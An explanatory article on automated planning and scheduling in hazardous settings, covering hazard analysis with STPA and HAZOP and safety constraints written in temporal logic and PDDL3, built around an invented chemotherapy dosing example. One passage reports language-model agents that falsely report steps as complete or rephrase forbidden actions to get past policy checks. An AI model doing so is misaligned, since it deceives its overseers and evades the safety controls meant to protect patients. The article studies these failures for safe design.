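# Planning and Scheduling by Autonomous Agents in Hazardous Work, and How Plans Are Checked for Safety

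## What planning under hazard involves

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program takes a description of the current situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and looks for a set of actions that reaches the goal. Space agencies have used it for probes and observatories, and the same methods apply to factories, hospitals and robots. In some of these settings the actions can injure people. A drug can poison a patient, for example, and a robot arm can strike someone nearby. Planning under hazard is the attempt to reach goals in such settings without injuring anyone, and to give other people good reason to expect that no one will be injured.

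An agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out. An adviser only recommends actions, and a person decides whether to follow them. An adviser can become an agent with little change. MATE, a program for the breast cancer team at the Royal Free Hospital in London, summarises each patient's data and suggests diagnoses, tests and treatments, while the clinicians remain responsible for every decision. John Fox, a British researcher in medical AI whose colleagues developed MATE, wrote in the magazine *ERCIM News* that with not much more than a "flick of a switch", any decision or care plan could run without human supervision.

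### Plans and schedules

A plan is a set of actions, with their order and conditions, meant to reach a goal. It can be a simple sequence, leave some steps unordered, or branch on a condition, such as postponing a dose if the blood count is too low. The program that makes the plan, called the planner, uses a domain model that describes the available actions, when the agent can do them, and what they change. A schedule is a plan with times and resources assigned to its actions. For example, a schedule for the plan "hydrate, then infuse" might set the infusion for nine o'clock, in a particular chair with a particular nurse.

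Scheduling involves choices, such as which task goes first, which machine does it, and sometimes which of two methods to use. For this reason, Smith, Frank and Jónsson of NASA's Ames Research Center, in *Bridging the Gap Between Planning and Scheduling* (2000), rejected the view that scheduling is what remains of planning once the actions have been chosen. But in scheduling the tasks are given and the choices form a small, fixed set, whereas in planning one choice opens up others, and usually nobody knows beforehand how many actions the goal will take.

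Smith and colleagues argued that many practical problems lie somewhere between planning and scheduling, and that neither field then had the right tools for them. Their example is a spacecraft travelling to a distant planet, which can turn and make observations between engine burns. Choosing an observation leads to a choice of instrument. The instruments point in different directions, so that choice changes the length of the turn, which may take up to 30 minutes. The instrument also needs calibration, which requires choosing a calibration target and turning towards it, and every turn uses fuel.

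Treatment with dangerous drugs is a mixed problem of this kind. Smith and colleagues note that a legal schedule is often easy to find, because the tasks can be spread over a long period, and that the hard part is finding a good one. Treatment is harder to spread out, because fluids given too early may no longer protect the patient when the drug is given, and the disease can progress during delays.

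### Hazard, risk and the safe state

The terms for danger come from safety engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. A more concrete definition helps in planning, because a program can only test for what its model describes. Here, a hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm, such as a patient with very few white blood cells or a person within reach of a moving robot.

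Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, how likely the dangerous event is, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. A planner can address any of these factors, for instance by keeping people out of the room, choosing a gentler action, or having an antidote ready before giving a drug.

The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Computation cannot determine that level, so somebody has to set it. In the guide, "safe" means protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, although many people take it to mean protected from all hazards. A plan that passes every test is therefore safe only with respect to the hazards that somebody identified.

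A safety constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must satisfy, whatever the goal. An agent may drop one goal in favour of another, but the constraints still apply.

When a plan goes wrong, the agent needs a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without the hazard growing. IEEE's *Failure state* describes how a spacecraft enters a safe state when its onboard monitors detect a threat to the vehicle, configuring itself so that it has power and can still receive commands from the ground. A definition from a 2013 ISO technical report, which the IADC Lexicon's *Safe State* entry reproduces for the drilling industry, includes two warnings. The first is that some safe states last only while something keeps controlling the process, as with an anaesthetised patient on a ventilator. The second is that a state that is safe in one respect can make a different hazardous event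 more likely, as when stopping a chemotherapy infusion halts the poisoning but leaves the tumour untreated.

### How a correct plan can injure someone

Suppose a patient is due a dose of cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug, and also has an infection. The agent's goal is to give the cisplatin and treat the infection. It plans to infuse the cisplatin and then give the antibiotic gentamicin the same evening. By the ordinary standard of planning, this plan is correct, because the pharmacy has both drugs, nothing prevents either step, and the steps achieve both parts of the goal. But both drugs can damage the kidneys, so the plan may cure the infection and leave the patient with badly damaged kidneys.

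The drug pair comes from *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support*, a 1994 safety review of cancer treatment by Hammond, Harris and colleagues. They use it to illustrate a general rule against taking an action that worsens a dangerous effect of a necessary treatment when there is an alternative without that effect. In another of their examples, the danger depends only on the order of the drugs. Doctors always give taxol before cisplatin because the reverse order can cause a severe shortage of the white cells that fight infection.

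The planner in the gentamicin case worked as designed. In classical planning, the form that most early research studied, a goal describes only what must be true at the end. Smith and colleagues list as one of its limits that a goal cannot require a condition to hold throughout the plan. Even if the domain model included kidney damage, the planner could return the same plan, with the damage listed among its effects, unless a constraint forbade the damage.

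Fox named this gap in a 1993 paper on the soundness and safety of expert systems, which apply a store of specialist knowledge to particular cases. Roughly, a system is sound if its knowledge is consistent and its program reasons from that knowledge as the designers intended. It is safe if acting on its conclusions does not cause avoidable harm. Fox, Hammond and colleagues (1994), in *Expert systems for safety-critical applications*, explained why soundness does not ensure safety. Knowledge is always incomplete and often uncertain, and people may understand poorly where it stops applying. So the advice can be unsafe even when the knowledge base has no demonstrable errors and the program runs as intended. They called this the problem of consequential safety and thought it inevitable in any field that nobody fully understands. Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, add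 some ordinary causes, such as an unusual combination of illnesses or a hospital that lacks the resources needed to follow the advice.

The gentamicin plan can cause harm without any malfunction, whereas dangerous technology is usually identified by the harm it can do when it fails. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), for example, defines safety-critical systems as those whose failure or malfunction can result in physical harm.

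Once somebody has recognised a hazard, they can write its avoidance into the goal, for example as "kidneys unharmed", and a sound planner will produce a plan that avoids it. Much of the technical work consists of doing this, but it does not help with hazards that nobody has recognised. Keeping safety conditions separate from goals is also practical, because goals change with every patient, whereas a rule against compounding kidney damage holds for all of them. Hammond and colleagues phrased their rules generally in the hope that people could reuse them outside medicine.

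Safety constraints have to include duties as well as prohibitions, because a plan with no actions satisfies every prohibition but can still allow harm. Chemotherapy, for example, suppresses the bone marrow, and a patient with few white cells can die of an untreated infection. Reducing the dose can make it ineffective, because the gap between a dose that acts on the tumour and a life-threatening one is usually narrow. Fox and Thomson include harm from inaction in their provisional scale of risk for medical software. The highest level covers advice that creates a hazard, such as recommending a drug that is wrong for the patient, and the next covers software that creates no hazard but may neglect a condition that needed treatment. Engineers face the same problem with machines that have no safe stopped state, which they must build to keep working after a fault. Anyone testing an agent therefore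 has to count the harm done by refusing to act.

### Where the subject comes from

Worry about the safety of automated decisions arose with expert systems in the 1980s, when hospitals and process plants began to use programs for decisions with serious consequences. *Safe expert systems* (Fox, 1990) described growing concern about catastrophic errors and, worse, catastrophes whose causes nobody could establish afterwards. A British report had already called for restrictions on unsupervised systems in safety-critical work. Fox complained that researchers had put great effort into logical inference and too little into sound procedures for deciding what to do.

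In the early 1990s Fox set up a project called RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions). The UK government's Department of Trade and Industry and the Science and Engineering Research Council funded it. Its partners were the Imperial Cancer Research Fund, where Fox worked; a London university college; a software firm; the ship classification society Lloyd's Register, which was interested in assessing safety-critical software; and a firm of solicitors, which was interested in who would be liable. According to Fox and colleagues, RED aimed to find general rules for reasoning about safety by studying real applications, to formalise a decision procedure that applies those rules explicitly, and to adapt the mathematical methods of software verification to knowledge bases. The review by Hammond and colleagues was part of this work, and was preparation for OaSiS, a program to help doctors follow written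 cancer treatment plans. *Safety and decision support in oncology* (1994) gives a longer account, describing how the team worked through the hazards with oncologists and pharmacists.

The main statement of the programme is *Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications*, a book by Fox and Subrata Das published in July 2000. In *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, Fox (2001) summarised the book's three parts: the medical background and design method, safety and hazard management in autonomous agents, and a formal treatment in logic. The book also set out a general model of an agent and PROforma, a language for writing clinical decisions and plans that a computer can run. In *The CREDO stack*, Fox later counted PROforma among the programme's chief results.

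The technology reached clinics, but mostly without the safety methods. In *John Fox on AI safety*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2014), Fox said that the attempt to make commercial systems carry out active safety management, which means watching for hazards and dealing with them while running, had "not yet achieved the traction" it needed. He had assumed that AI developers would accept a duty of care like that of drug companies, and called the assumption naïve. Suppliers, he said, concentrated on getting and keeping customers, and proving a product safe is expensive and may reveal that it works less well than its maker claims. Fox thought that the AI business would probably need regulation much like that of the drug industry. He also thought that researchers have their own duty of care, and urged them to lead the discussion of safety. Fox's own methods had gone unadopted, and he offered no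 survey of the market, but he had been saying much the same for a decade. In 2003, Fox and Thomson wrote that developers of medical decision software had cared more about efficacy than safety, and that the field appeared to have no generally accepted standards of good practice.

### The example: a dose of cisplatin

A larger version of the cisplatin case can illustrate most of the ideas in the subject. In it, an agent has to arrange a patient's doses under four rules. The clinical facts behind the rules come from Hammond and colleagues, but the numbers are invented, and the example is not medical advice.

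| Rule in the example | Clinical basis in Hammond and colleagues | Invented part |
|---|---|---|
| A blood count precedes every dose | Chemotherapy suppresses the bone marrow; low counts can lead to life-threatening infection or bleeding | The rule in this strict form |
| Hydration starts 2 to 4 hours before cisplatin | Fluids beforehand help to avoid dehydration from vomiting | Both time limits |
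| The cisplatin infusion takes 1 to 3 hours | None | Both time limits |
| No gentamicin from the start of the infusion until 24 hours after it ends | Antibiotics that harm the kidneys are dangerous during cisplatin treatment and immediately after it | The 24 hours |

If the cisplatin starts at noon, hydration has to begin between eight and ten in the morning. The infusion ends between one and three in the afternoon, and gentamicin is allowed 24 hours after it ends, so the agent cannot know the exact time in advance. If the patient develops an infection that evening, gentamicin is still forbidden, and the agent must find another antibiotic or call a doctor.

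### The order of the work

People who know the setting first look for hazards, derive constraints from them, and write each constraint in a form that a program can test. A planner then searches for actions that reach the goal within the constraints. In medicine, the planner may be a search program or a large language model, and it usually starts from a clinical protocol, a written treatment plan giving the steps, doses, timing and conditions for a class of patients. The plan next needs times and resources and, where outcomes are uncertain, limits on its risk. Before the first action, a plan checker, a program separate from the planner, tests the plan against the constraints. During execution, a runtime monitor examines each action or state and can block an action or raise an alarm. The agent may then have to retreat to a safe state or replan, which means making a new plan from the current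 state. Finally, the people responsible test the whole system and decide what it may do without a person's approval. Any of these steps can reveal a hazard missing from the first list, in which case the constraints must be revised and the later steps repeated.

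## Finding the hazards and deriving the constraints

The rule against giving gentamicin near a dose of cisplatin exists because both drugs damage the kidneys. People have to supply this kind of knowledge to a planner, and they will miss hazards if they list only the ones that occur to them. Hazard analysis makes the search systematic and produces a list of constraints for the planner, with a reason for each.

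Older methods look mainly for parts that break. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at MIT, assumes that accidents can also happen when every part works as designed. The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs indicated a landing. The legs produced false signals as they unfolded, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Such signals were normal for those legs, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements. The gentamicin plan is a similar hazard.

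### STPA step by step

The analysis begins by listing losses, meaning anything of value that the people concerned are not willing to lose. For the cisplatin agent, these are injury to the patient and failure to control the tumour. The next step is to list hazards, which the handbook defines as states of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. The two are listed separately because designers control only some of the causes of a loss. Engineers at a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radioactive material, but they cannot control the wind that would carry it towards a city. Similarly, a hospital can avoid giving cisplatin to a patient who has hardly any white cells left, but it cannot keep every germ away from that patient.

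A hazard also has to be a state that the system never needs to enter. "Aircraft in flight" does not qualify, although flying is dangerous, because an aircraft has to fly to be useful. Similarly, chemotherapy normally suppresses the bone marrow, so listing "suppressed marrow" as a hazard would forbid the treatment. The hazard has to be a blood count below a level that a clinician sets. The example needs three more hazards: two kidney-damaging drugs acting at once, dehydration around the time of the infusion, and a tumour left untreated when the patient could tolerate treatment.

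Inverting a hazard gives a constraint. For example, "two kidney-damaging drugs act at once" becomes "two kidney-damaging drugs must never act at once". Another kind of constraint applies when prevention has failed. For example, if the count falls below the level, the agent must detect this and act to limit the harm.

The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards, and each controller has a process model, its current information about what it controls. In the example, an oncologist supervises the agent, the agent orders drugs, a nurse and a pump deliver them, and the laboratory returns blood counts. The diagram alone can expose a fault. The agent is responsible for keeping gentamicin away from cisplatin, but if the ward doctors prescribe antibiotics through a separate computer system, it receives no feedback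 when they prescribe gentamicin.

Next, the analysts ask when each command would be unsafe. STPA has four categories of unsafe action, and the table lists examples of each for giving cisplatin. As before, the numbers are invented and the example is not medical advice.

| Kind of unsafe action | Example | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | A dose is due and the blood count permits it, but the agent gives none | Untreated tumour | Give the dose or refer the decision to a doctor |
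| Given wrongly | The agent gives a dose although the count is below the stated level | Low blood count | No dose without a recent count at or above the level |
| Given wrongly | The agent gives a dose an hour after a dose of gentamicin | Two kidney-damaging drugs at once | No cisplatin while gentamicin is still acting |
| Wrong time or order | The infusion starts one hour after hydration starts | Dehydration | Start the infusion 2 to 4 hours after hydration starts |
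| Wrong duration | The infusion stops before the full dose is in | Untreated tumour | Complete the dose unless a doctor stops it |
| Wrong duration | The infusion takes five hours | None listed | Complete the infusion in 1 to 3 hours |

The table shows two problems with the example's original rules. First, they restrict gentamicin only once the infusion has started, so they allow a dose an hour beforehand, which would still be in the body when the cisplatin went in. A pharmacist would have to say how much this matters. The example keeps its four rules for simplicity. Second, the time limit on the infusion doesn't correspond to any hazard. Leveson and Thomas say that an unsafe action with no matching hazard may mean that a hazard is missing. The analysts should ask what harm a slower or faster infusion would do, and either add the hazard or drop the limit.

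Leveson and Thomas describe the four kinds as provably complete, with sub-cases such as too large or too small a dose. Their claim covers only the ways a command can go wrong, not the circumstances that make it wrong. Those are open-ended, so somebody still had to think of the case where a patient had just received gentamicin.

The last step is to look for causes. A controller may give a bad command because it has broken down, its decision rule is faulty, another controller misdirected it, or its process model is wrong. In the handbook's main example, an aircraft's braking computer may briefly receive a wheel speed of zero while the anti-skid system is working. It then registers the aircraft as stopped and does not brake. The cisplatin agent could make a similar mistake by treating last month's blood count as today's. A correct command can also be carried out incorrectly, for instance if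 a nurse sets the pump to the wrong rate.

Agents built on language models add their own causes. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that invent a patient's symptoms when information is missing, or lose a safety instruction as the text they work from grows. An agent may report five steps complete after carrying out two, or rephrase a forbidden action until it gets past the policy. Causes like these lead to more specific constraints. For example, the agent might have to take every blood count from the dated laboratory record and never from its own notes.

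### HAZOP and when to use it

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is an older method from the chemical industry. A team goes through a design piece by piece and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each quantity in it. For example, "more" flow through an infusion pump could cause an overdose, and "no" flow could mean a blocked line. The team then asks what could cause each deviation, what it would lead to, and what protection exists.

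STPA's four kinds of unsafe action work rather like guide words, but they apply to a controller's commands and the circumstances in which it gives them. HAZOP therefore suits equipment whose design has settled, such as the pump and its tubing. STPA can start earlier, when little more than the responsibilities is known, and it suits systems in which software and people make the decisions. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that traditional methods found, and more, at much lower cost. But they are advocates of the method, and they cite presentations at STPA workshops as evidence.

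In *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022) of the University of York compared two ways of analysing small robots that deliver packages around a building. They first listed, for each decision, the true state of the surroundings, the state recorded in the robot's model, and the robot's options. A robot that misses a blind corner and keeps its speed may hit someone, and one that registers a corner where there is none may also be dangerous, because it may stop suddenly. They then applied HAZOP only to the points that fed into dangerous decisions, and ended with 32 safety requirements. A full HAZOP of the same system ran to 834 lines and added no requirements for the robots. This was one system, analysed by the people who had devised the shorter method, but the result suggests that guide words are best kept for places where an earlier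 analysis has found danger.

### From people's values to rules for tools

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, January 2026) adapts STPA to language-model agents. Its example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar, with tools to list events, change an event and send email. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues, although there is no attacker and every tool works.

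The developers first identify the people the agent affects and what they value, then invert each value to get a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other attendees value timely news, so late notice is a loss. The developers then ask which behaviour could cause each loss and which losses are important enough to address. Doshi and colleagues arrive at two requirements. Emails about an event may contain only its essential details (time, location, title and description), and nothing private unless the user has explicitly authorised it. The agent must also promptly notify all the other attendees whenever it changes an event.

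A program cannot test for "essential" or "promptly", so each requirement needs a more exact specification. The privacy requirement becomes a rule about the flow of information:

- The details of an event are private to people who are not attending it.
- Anything derived from private information is at least as private.
- No email may contain data that is private to its recipient.

The notification requirement becomes an ordering rule that every change to an event must be followed directly by one email to each attendee. This rule loses some of the requirement's meaning because "directly" sets no time limit. Because the agent must notify attendees, it also can't satisfy the privacy rule by never sending email.

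Doshi and colleagues propose to enforce such rules in four tiers:

| Tier | Effect | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Denies the action automatically | Private data going into an email |
| Require | Makes the action compulsory | Notifying each attendee after a change |
| Allow | Lets the action proceed without asking | The first notification to each attendee |
| Confirm | Asks the user first | Deliberately including private information |

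Developers can set the tiers strictly or loosely. A cautious developer might block all email once the agent has read the calendar, while another might allow emails that use approved templates and ask for confirmation only when the recipient is outside the company. Confirmation requests should be rare, because people who receive too many stop paying attention to them. The scheme also depends on labels for every tool that state what it can do, whether its data are confidential and how far its output can be trusted. Doshi and colleagues would add these labels to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

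To test the idea, they described the tools, messages and labels in Alloy, a modelling language based on logic. Alloy's analyser searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed size for one that contains a hazard, such as private data reaching an unauthorised tool. It quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added. Under the rules, the agent could still reschedule an event and email the participants.

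This is not a guarantee for a working agent, because the search would miss a leak that needs a longer sequence, the analysis relies on the labels being right, and the program that would intercept real tool calls had not been built yet. The analyser also checks only for hazards that somebody has written down. Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with one narrow task, because it is hard to state precise requirements for an agent that can do anything.

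### Language models as hazard analysts

STPA takes a lot of work. Analyzing a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios to explain them, according to Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. They gave part of the job to GPT-4o, a model that is now several generations old. They provided the handbook's aircraft-braking example, including the control diagram, and asked for 50 unsafe actions and 50 scenarios. Reviewers familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe actions (78%) correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. They judged 49 of the scenarios (98%) correct and useful. In two earlier studies, only about half of such output, or less, was correct.

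The 98% deserves little weight. The list of hazards in the prompt included some from unrelated systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those. The reviewers passed all 22, including one about a satellite that could not collect scientific data, even though the system being analyzed was an aircraft's brakes. The handbook is also public, so the model may have seen the example in training. Finally, both percentages measure only how much of the output was good, so they don't capture the main danger, which is what the output left out.

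A smaller test by Raeisdanaei and colleagues comes closer to measuring omissions. The model had to identify which hazards could lead to which losses, for 75 pairs from five systems. It found every link in the handbook and at least one that was missing from it, between exposing a bystander to radiation and injuring a bystander. It also proposed too many links. Half of the links it proposed for the radiation-therapy system were not in the handbook.

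*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates an empty slot for each pairing of a command with a kind of unsafe action, so that the model does not skip cases. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or a reason why none applies. Automatic checks look for typical faults of machine-written analyses, such as constraints too vague to test ("the system should be safe") and references to unverified safety standards.

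Tetteh and colleagues then had the tool analyse its own design. A strong pair of Claude models recovered 18 of 21 principles for writing a sound analysis and all 8 principles for governing the tool, while a weaker pair recovered 12 and 3. The models' instructions already contained these principles, and the scoring matched word patterns, so the test provides little evidence about whether the tool can find hazards that nobody knows. It does suggest that the choice of model greatly affects what the tool lists.

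### Learning constraints from experts

Experts often keep to limits that nobody has written down. *Learning Constraints via Demonstration for Safe Planning* (Kuter, Levine and colleagues, 2007) describes a program meant to recover such limits from a recording of an expert at work. The expert was an airspace manager, whose job is to move blocks of airspace so that aircraft do not collide. The designers supplied templates, such as "this aircraft has a maximum altitude", and the program filled in the numbers.

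The simplest version takes the lowest and highest values in the recording as the limits. With only a few examples, this is too restrictive, because the expert may never have needed the full range. A Bayesian version starts with a rough estimate of the limits and revises it after each example. Suppose that the expert never breaks the true limits *l* and *u*, and is equally likely to choose any altitude between them. After *n* independent choices, all of them between *l* and *u*, the probability of that pair of limits is

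P(*l*, *u* | data) ∝ P(*l*, *u*) / (*u* − *l*)ⁿ

and any pair that excludes one of the choices has probability zero. Wide limits therefore lose ground as examples accumulate, because an expert with more room would probably have used it. The designers can also set the level of caution. They choose a small probability ε, and the planner uses an upper limit that has only that probability of being higher than the true one. With ε at zero, the limit is the highest altitude that the expert actually used.

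In *Inferring and Applying Safety Constraints to Guide an Ensemble of Planners*, Rebguns, Green and colleagues (2008) tested the method in a larger planning system that learned from a single demonstration. They compared the airspaces the system moved with those an expert moved, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Over five cases, the system scored 0.429 with the learned constraints and 0.375 without them. The gain is small, and the score measures resemblance to an expert rather than safety. Rebguns and colleagues warn that the learned limits may not be the true ones.

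The templates are a more serious restriction. Such a program could learn from hospital records how long before cisplatin nurses usually start hydration. But it could learn to keep gentamicin away from cisplatin only if someone had supplied a template relating the two drugs, and anyone who can write that template already suspects the hazard.

### Is "hazard" the right starting point?

Some safety engineers think that searching for hazards is a mistake. In *Safety Protocols*, Cant and Mahony (2012), of Australia's defence research organisation, argued that a hazard is too loosely defined to base a safety analysis on. A release of poison is a hazard, but so is an event that causes the release, and an event that causes that event, and the definition gives no point at which to stop. Analysts rely on imagination to find hazards and can never be confident that they have found them all. They also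 need to know the design in detail, so their work tends to come too late to influence it.

Cant and Mahony propose starting from dangerous physical flows, such as heat, moving objects, poisons and explosives. The list is finite, so an analyst can use it as a checklist. The next step is to set a policy for keeping each flow from harming people, by weakening it, isolating it or protecting the people. Engineers then give each system constraints that together carry out the policy. For a warship's radar and targeting lasers, the policy sets aside a region where the beams may operate and people do not enter. Cant and Mahony admit that this is a way of thinking about safety and far from a complete method.

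The STPA handbook, published six years later, addresses part of the objection. It recommends listing no more than about ten hazards, each a state of the whole system, and leaves the chains of causes to the last step. Constraints are derived by simply inverting the hazards, so both approaches end up producing constraints. Recording the hazard also preserves the reason for the constraint, which a doctor needs when the constraint blocks a treatment.

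The checklist of flows also fits medicine badly. Cisplatin is a poison that has to reach the patient, and an untreated tumour involves no dangerous flow. But the complaint about stopping still applies. Analysts using STPA can tell when they have considered every kind of unsafe action for every command, but not whether they have thought of every circumstance.

### Hazards missing from the list

The analysis sometimes contains signs of a missing hazard, such as the infusion limit with no hazard behind it, or the agent that has to avoid gentamicin but gets no information about prescriptions. Another sign may be a plan that passes every test but that an experienced nurse would refuse to carry out. The nurse's reason is probably a missing constraint. If nobody looks at the plans, the missing hazard may go unnoticed until someone is injured.

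Hazard analysis misses some hazards because the description of the surroundings is incomplete. Osborne and colleagues found that their method depended on a complete description. The York building's control system could slow the robots at permanent blind corners, but a bag left beside a desk creates a blind corner that no map shows. The researchers therefore required the robot to detect when it could not see as far as usual, a requirement that covers many obstacles nobody has listed.

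Using several methods helps because each misses different things. STPA examines commands, HAZOP examines equipment, recordings of experts can reveal unwritten limits, and a language model can propose items for people to accept or reject. General safety rules from other cancer treatments can serve as further prompts. It also helps to give the agent a narrow task and to make it ask a person when something is labeled "unsure".

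Constraints on the patient's condition give some protection against causes of harm that nobody foresaw. A rule that stops treatment when kidney function falls sharply would respond to a harmful drug combination even if no list included it, but would not protect an organ that nobody was monitoring.

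## Writing safety constraints that a program can check

Hazard analysis produces constraints in ordinary English, such as "no dose without a recent count". A planner or plan checker needs each constraint in a notation with an exact meaning, and notations differ in what they can express.

### Kinds of constraint

The simplest constraints concern a single state. A program can test "cisplatin and gentamicin must never act at the same time" by looking at each moment of the plan separately. Planning languages also attach such conditions to actions as preconditions, such as allowing the agent to start an infusion only if a nurse is present. A dont-disturb constraint, which stops a plan from undoing something that was true at the start, needs only a comparison with the first state.

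The rule "a blood count precedes every dose" constrains the order of actions, but the state at the time of a dose may not show what came before it. A modeller can work around this by adding a fact called "fresh count" to the domain model. A blood test makes the fact true, a dose makes it false, and every dose has it as a precondition. But each new rule added this way changes the descriptions of several actions, and a doctor reviewing the rule has to piece it together from them. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, can express the whole rule in one line.

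Limits on time and quantity need numbers. Signal Temporal Logic, a notation engineers use for machines and robots, attaches time intervals to the temporal operators and can compare measurements with thresholds. The gentamicin rule written in this notation needs a clause such as "whenever an infusion ends, no gentamicin from 0 to 24 hours afterwards".

Some rules concern permission and obligation. For example, the agent must call a doctor when the count is low, and a doctor may authorise gentamicin in an emergency. Temporal logic can express both as conditions on events: a call follows every low count, and no gentamicin is given during the forbidden period without authorisation. But if nobody calls the doctor after a low count, the formula is false and does not specify what the agent should do next. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can also describe the duties that arise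 when someone fails to meet an earlier one. The OaSiS project had its own operators for such ideas.

### Linear temporal logic on finite traces

A trace is the sequence of states and actions that a plan produces when it runs. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes the order in which things happen in a trace. LTL was originally defined for traces that never end, such as those of an operating system, and a version called LTLf covers traces that end, such as those of a course of treatment. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce safe plans, defines the safety of a plan in LTLf because a plan is a finite sequence.

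A formula starts from propositions such as *dose*, each true or false at each step. Logical signs join them: ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). The temporal operators below apply to a trace with steps 0 to *n*.

| Operator | In words | Exact condition at step *i* |
|---|---|---|
| G φ (always) | φ is true from now to the end | φ at every step *j* with *i* ≤ *j* ≤ *n* |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true now or later | φ at some step *j* with *i* ≤ *j* ≤ *n* |
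| X φ (next) | There is a next step, and φ is true there | *i* < *n*, and φ at *i* + 1 |
| N φ (weak next) | If there is a next step, φ is true there | *i* = *n*, or φ at *i* + 1 |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ happens, and φ is true until then | ψ at some *j* ≥ *i*, and φ at every step from *i* to *j* − 1 |
| φ W ψ (weak until) | The same, except that ψ may never happen if φ stays true | φ U ψ, or G φ |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. Next and until are enough to define the rest. For example, F φ is the same as "true U φ", G φ is ¬F¬φ, and N φ is ¬X¬φ.

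Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*, use similar formulas for robots that assemble parts. They write "A before B" as ¬B U A and "never C and D together" as G ¬(C ∧ D). The first formula also requires A to happen at some point, which it would not if it used the weak until operator. Each proposition has a structured name that gives the process, product, machine, event and context, so that the program can match the proposition to something observed on the factory floor.

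### The blood-count rule

Let *dose* be true at a step where the agent gives cisplatin, and *count* at a step where the laboratory reports a blood count, with one event per step. The rule "every dose needs a fresh blood count" becomes

(¬dose W count) ∧ G(dose → N(¬dose W count))

The first half forbids any dose before the first count. The second half forbids another dose after each dose, from the next step until a new count.

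The trace *count, dose, count, dose* satisfies the formula. The count at step 0 ends the first ban. The dose at step 1 starts a new ban at step 2, and the count at that step ends it. No step follows the dose at step 3, so the weak next is true automatically.

The trace *count, dose, dose* does not satisfy the formula. After the dose at step 1, no dose is allowed from step 2 until there is a new count, but step 2 is a dose without a new count. The part ¬dose W count is therefore false at step 2, which makes the whole formula false.

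Small changes to the formula would make it wrong. Without N, the ban would begin at the same step as the dose, so every dose would violate it. With X instead of N, the first trace would fail because X requires another step after the final dose. With U instead of W, a patient who needed no cisplatin would still need a count.

"Eventually check the count", written F count, is too weak because the trace *dose, count* satisfies it, even though the result arrives after the drug has been given. "Never give a nephrotoxic (kidney-damaging) drug", written G ¬nephrotoxic, is too strong because it stops the agent from treating the tumour with cisplatin, which is nephrotoxic. The hazard was two nephrotoxic drugs acting together, so the formula should be G ¬(cisplatin-active ∧ gentamicin-active).

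Even the full blood-count formula expresses only part of what a doctor means. In the formula, "fresh" means "since the last dose", so a two-month-old count would be enough for a first dose. The formula also doesn't include the result of the count. To fix this, *count* must be replaced with *good-count*, a count at or above the level the clinician sets, and the rule needs another clause, G(low-count → (¬dose W good-count)), which bans doses after a low count until there is a good one. Without this clause, the trace *good-count, low-count, dose* would pass, because the good count has already ended the ban.

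### Constraints in PDDL3

Most planners take their input in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file describes the available actions, and a problem file gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) added constraints on the whole sequence of states, for use in a planning competition. Modellers can put these in the domain file, where they apply to every problem. Gerevini and Long had in mind safety conditions and legal rules that a plan could physically break but must not.

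| PDDL3 | Meaning | LTLf |
|---|---|---|
| `(always a)` | *a* in every state | G a |
| `(sometime a)` | *a* in at least one state | F a |
| `(at end a)` | *a* in the last state | F G a |
| `(at-most-once a)` | *a* during one unbroken stretch at most | G(a → (a W G ¬a)) |
| `(sometime-after a b)` | Whenever *a*, then *b* at that moment or later | G(a → F b) |
| `(sometime-before a b)` | *b* at some point before any *a* | ¬a W (b ∧ ¬a) |
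| `(within t a)` | *a* by time *t* | No direct equivalent |
| `(always-within t a b)` | *b* within *t* of every *a* | No direct equivalent |

Specialists can evidently make mistakes in these formulas too. The 2005 report's formula for `at-most-once` uses until, where the formula here uses weak until. Gerevini and Long's own definition allows *a* to remain true to the end of the plan, but their formula is false in that case because it requires a moment from which *a* stays false.

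In PDDL3, the rule against two kidney-damaging drugs is easy to write:

`(always (not (and (active cisplatin) (active gentamicin))))`

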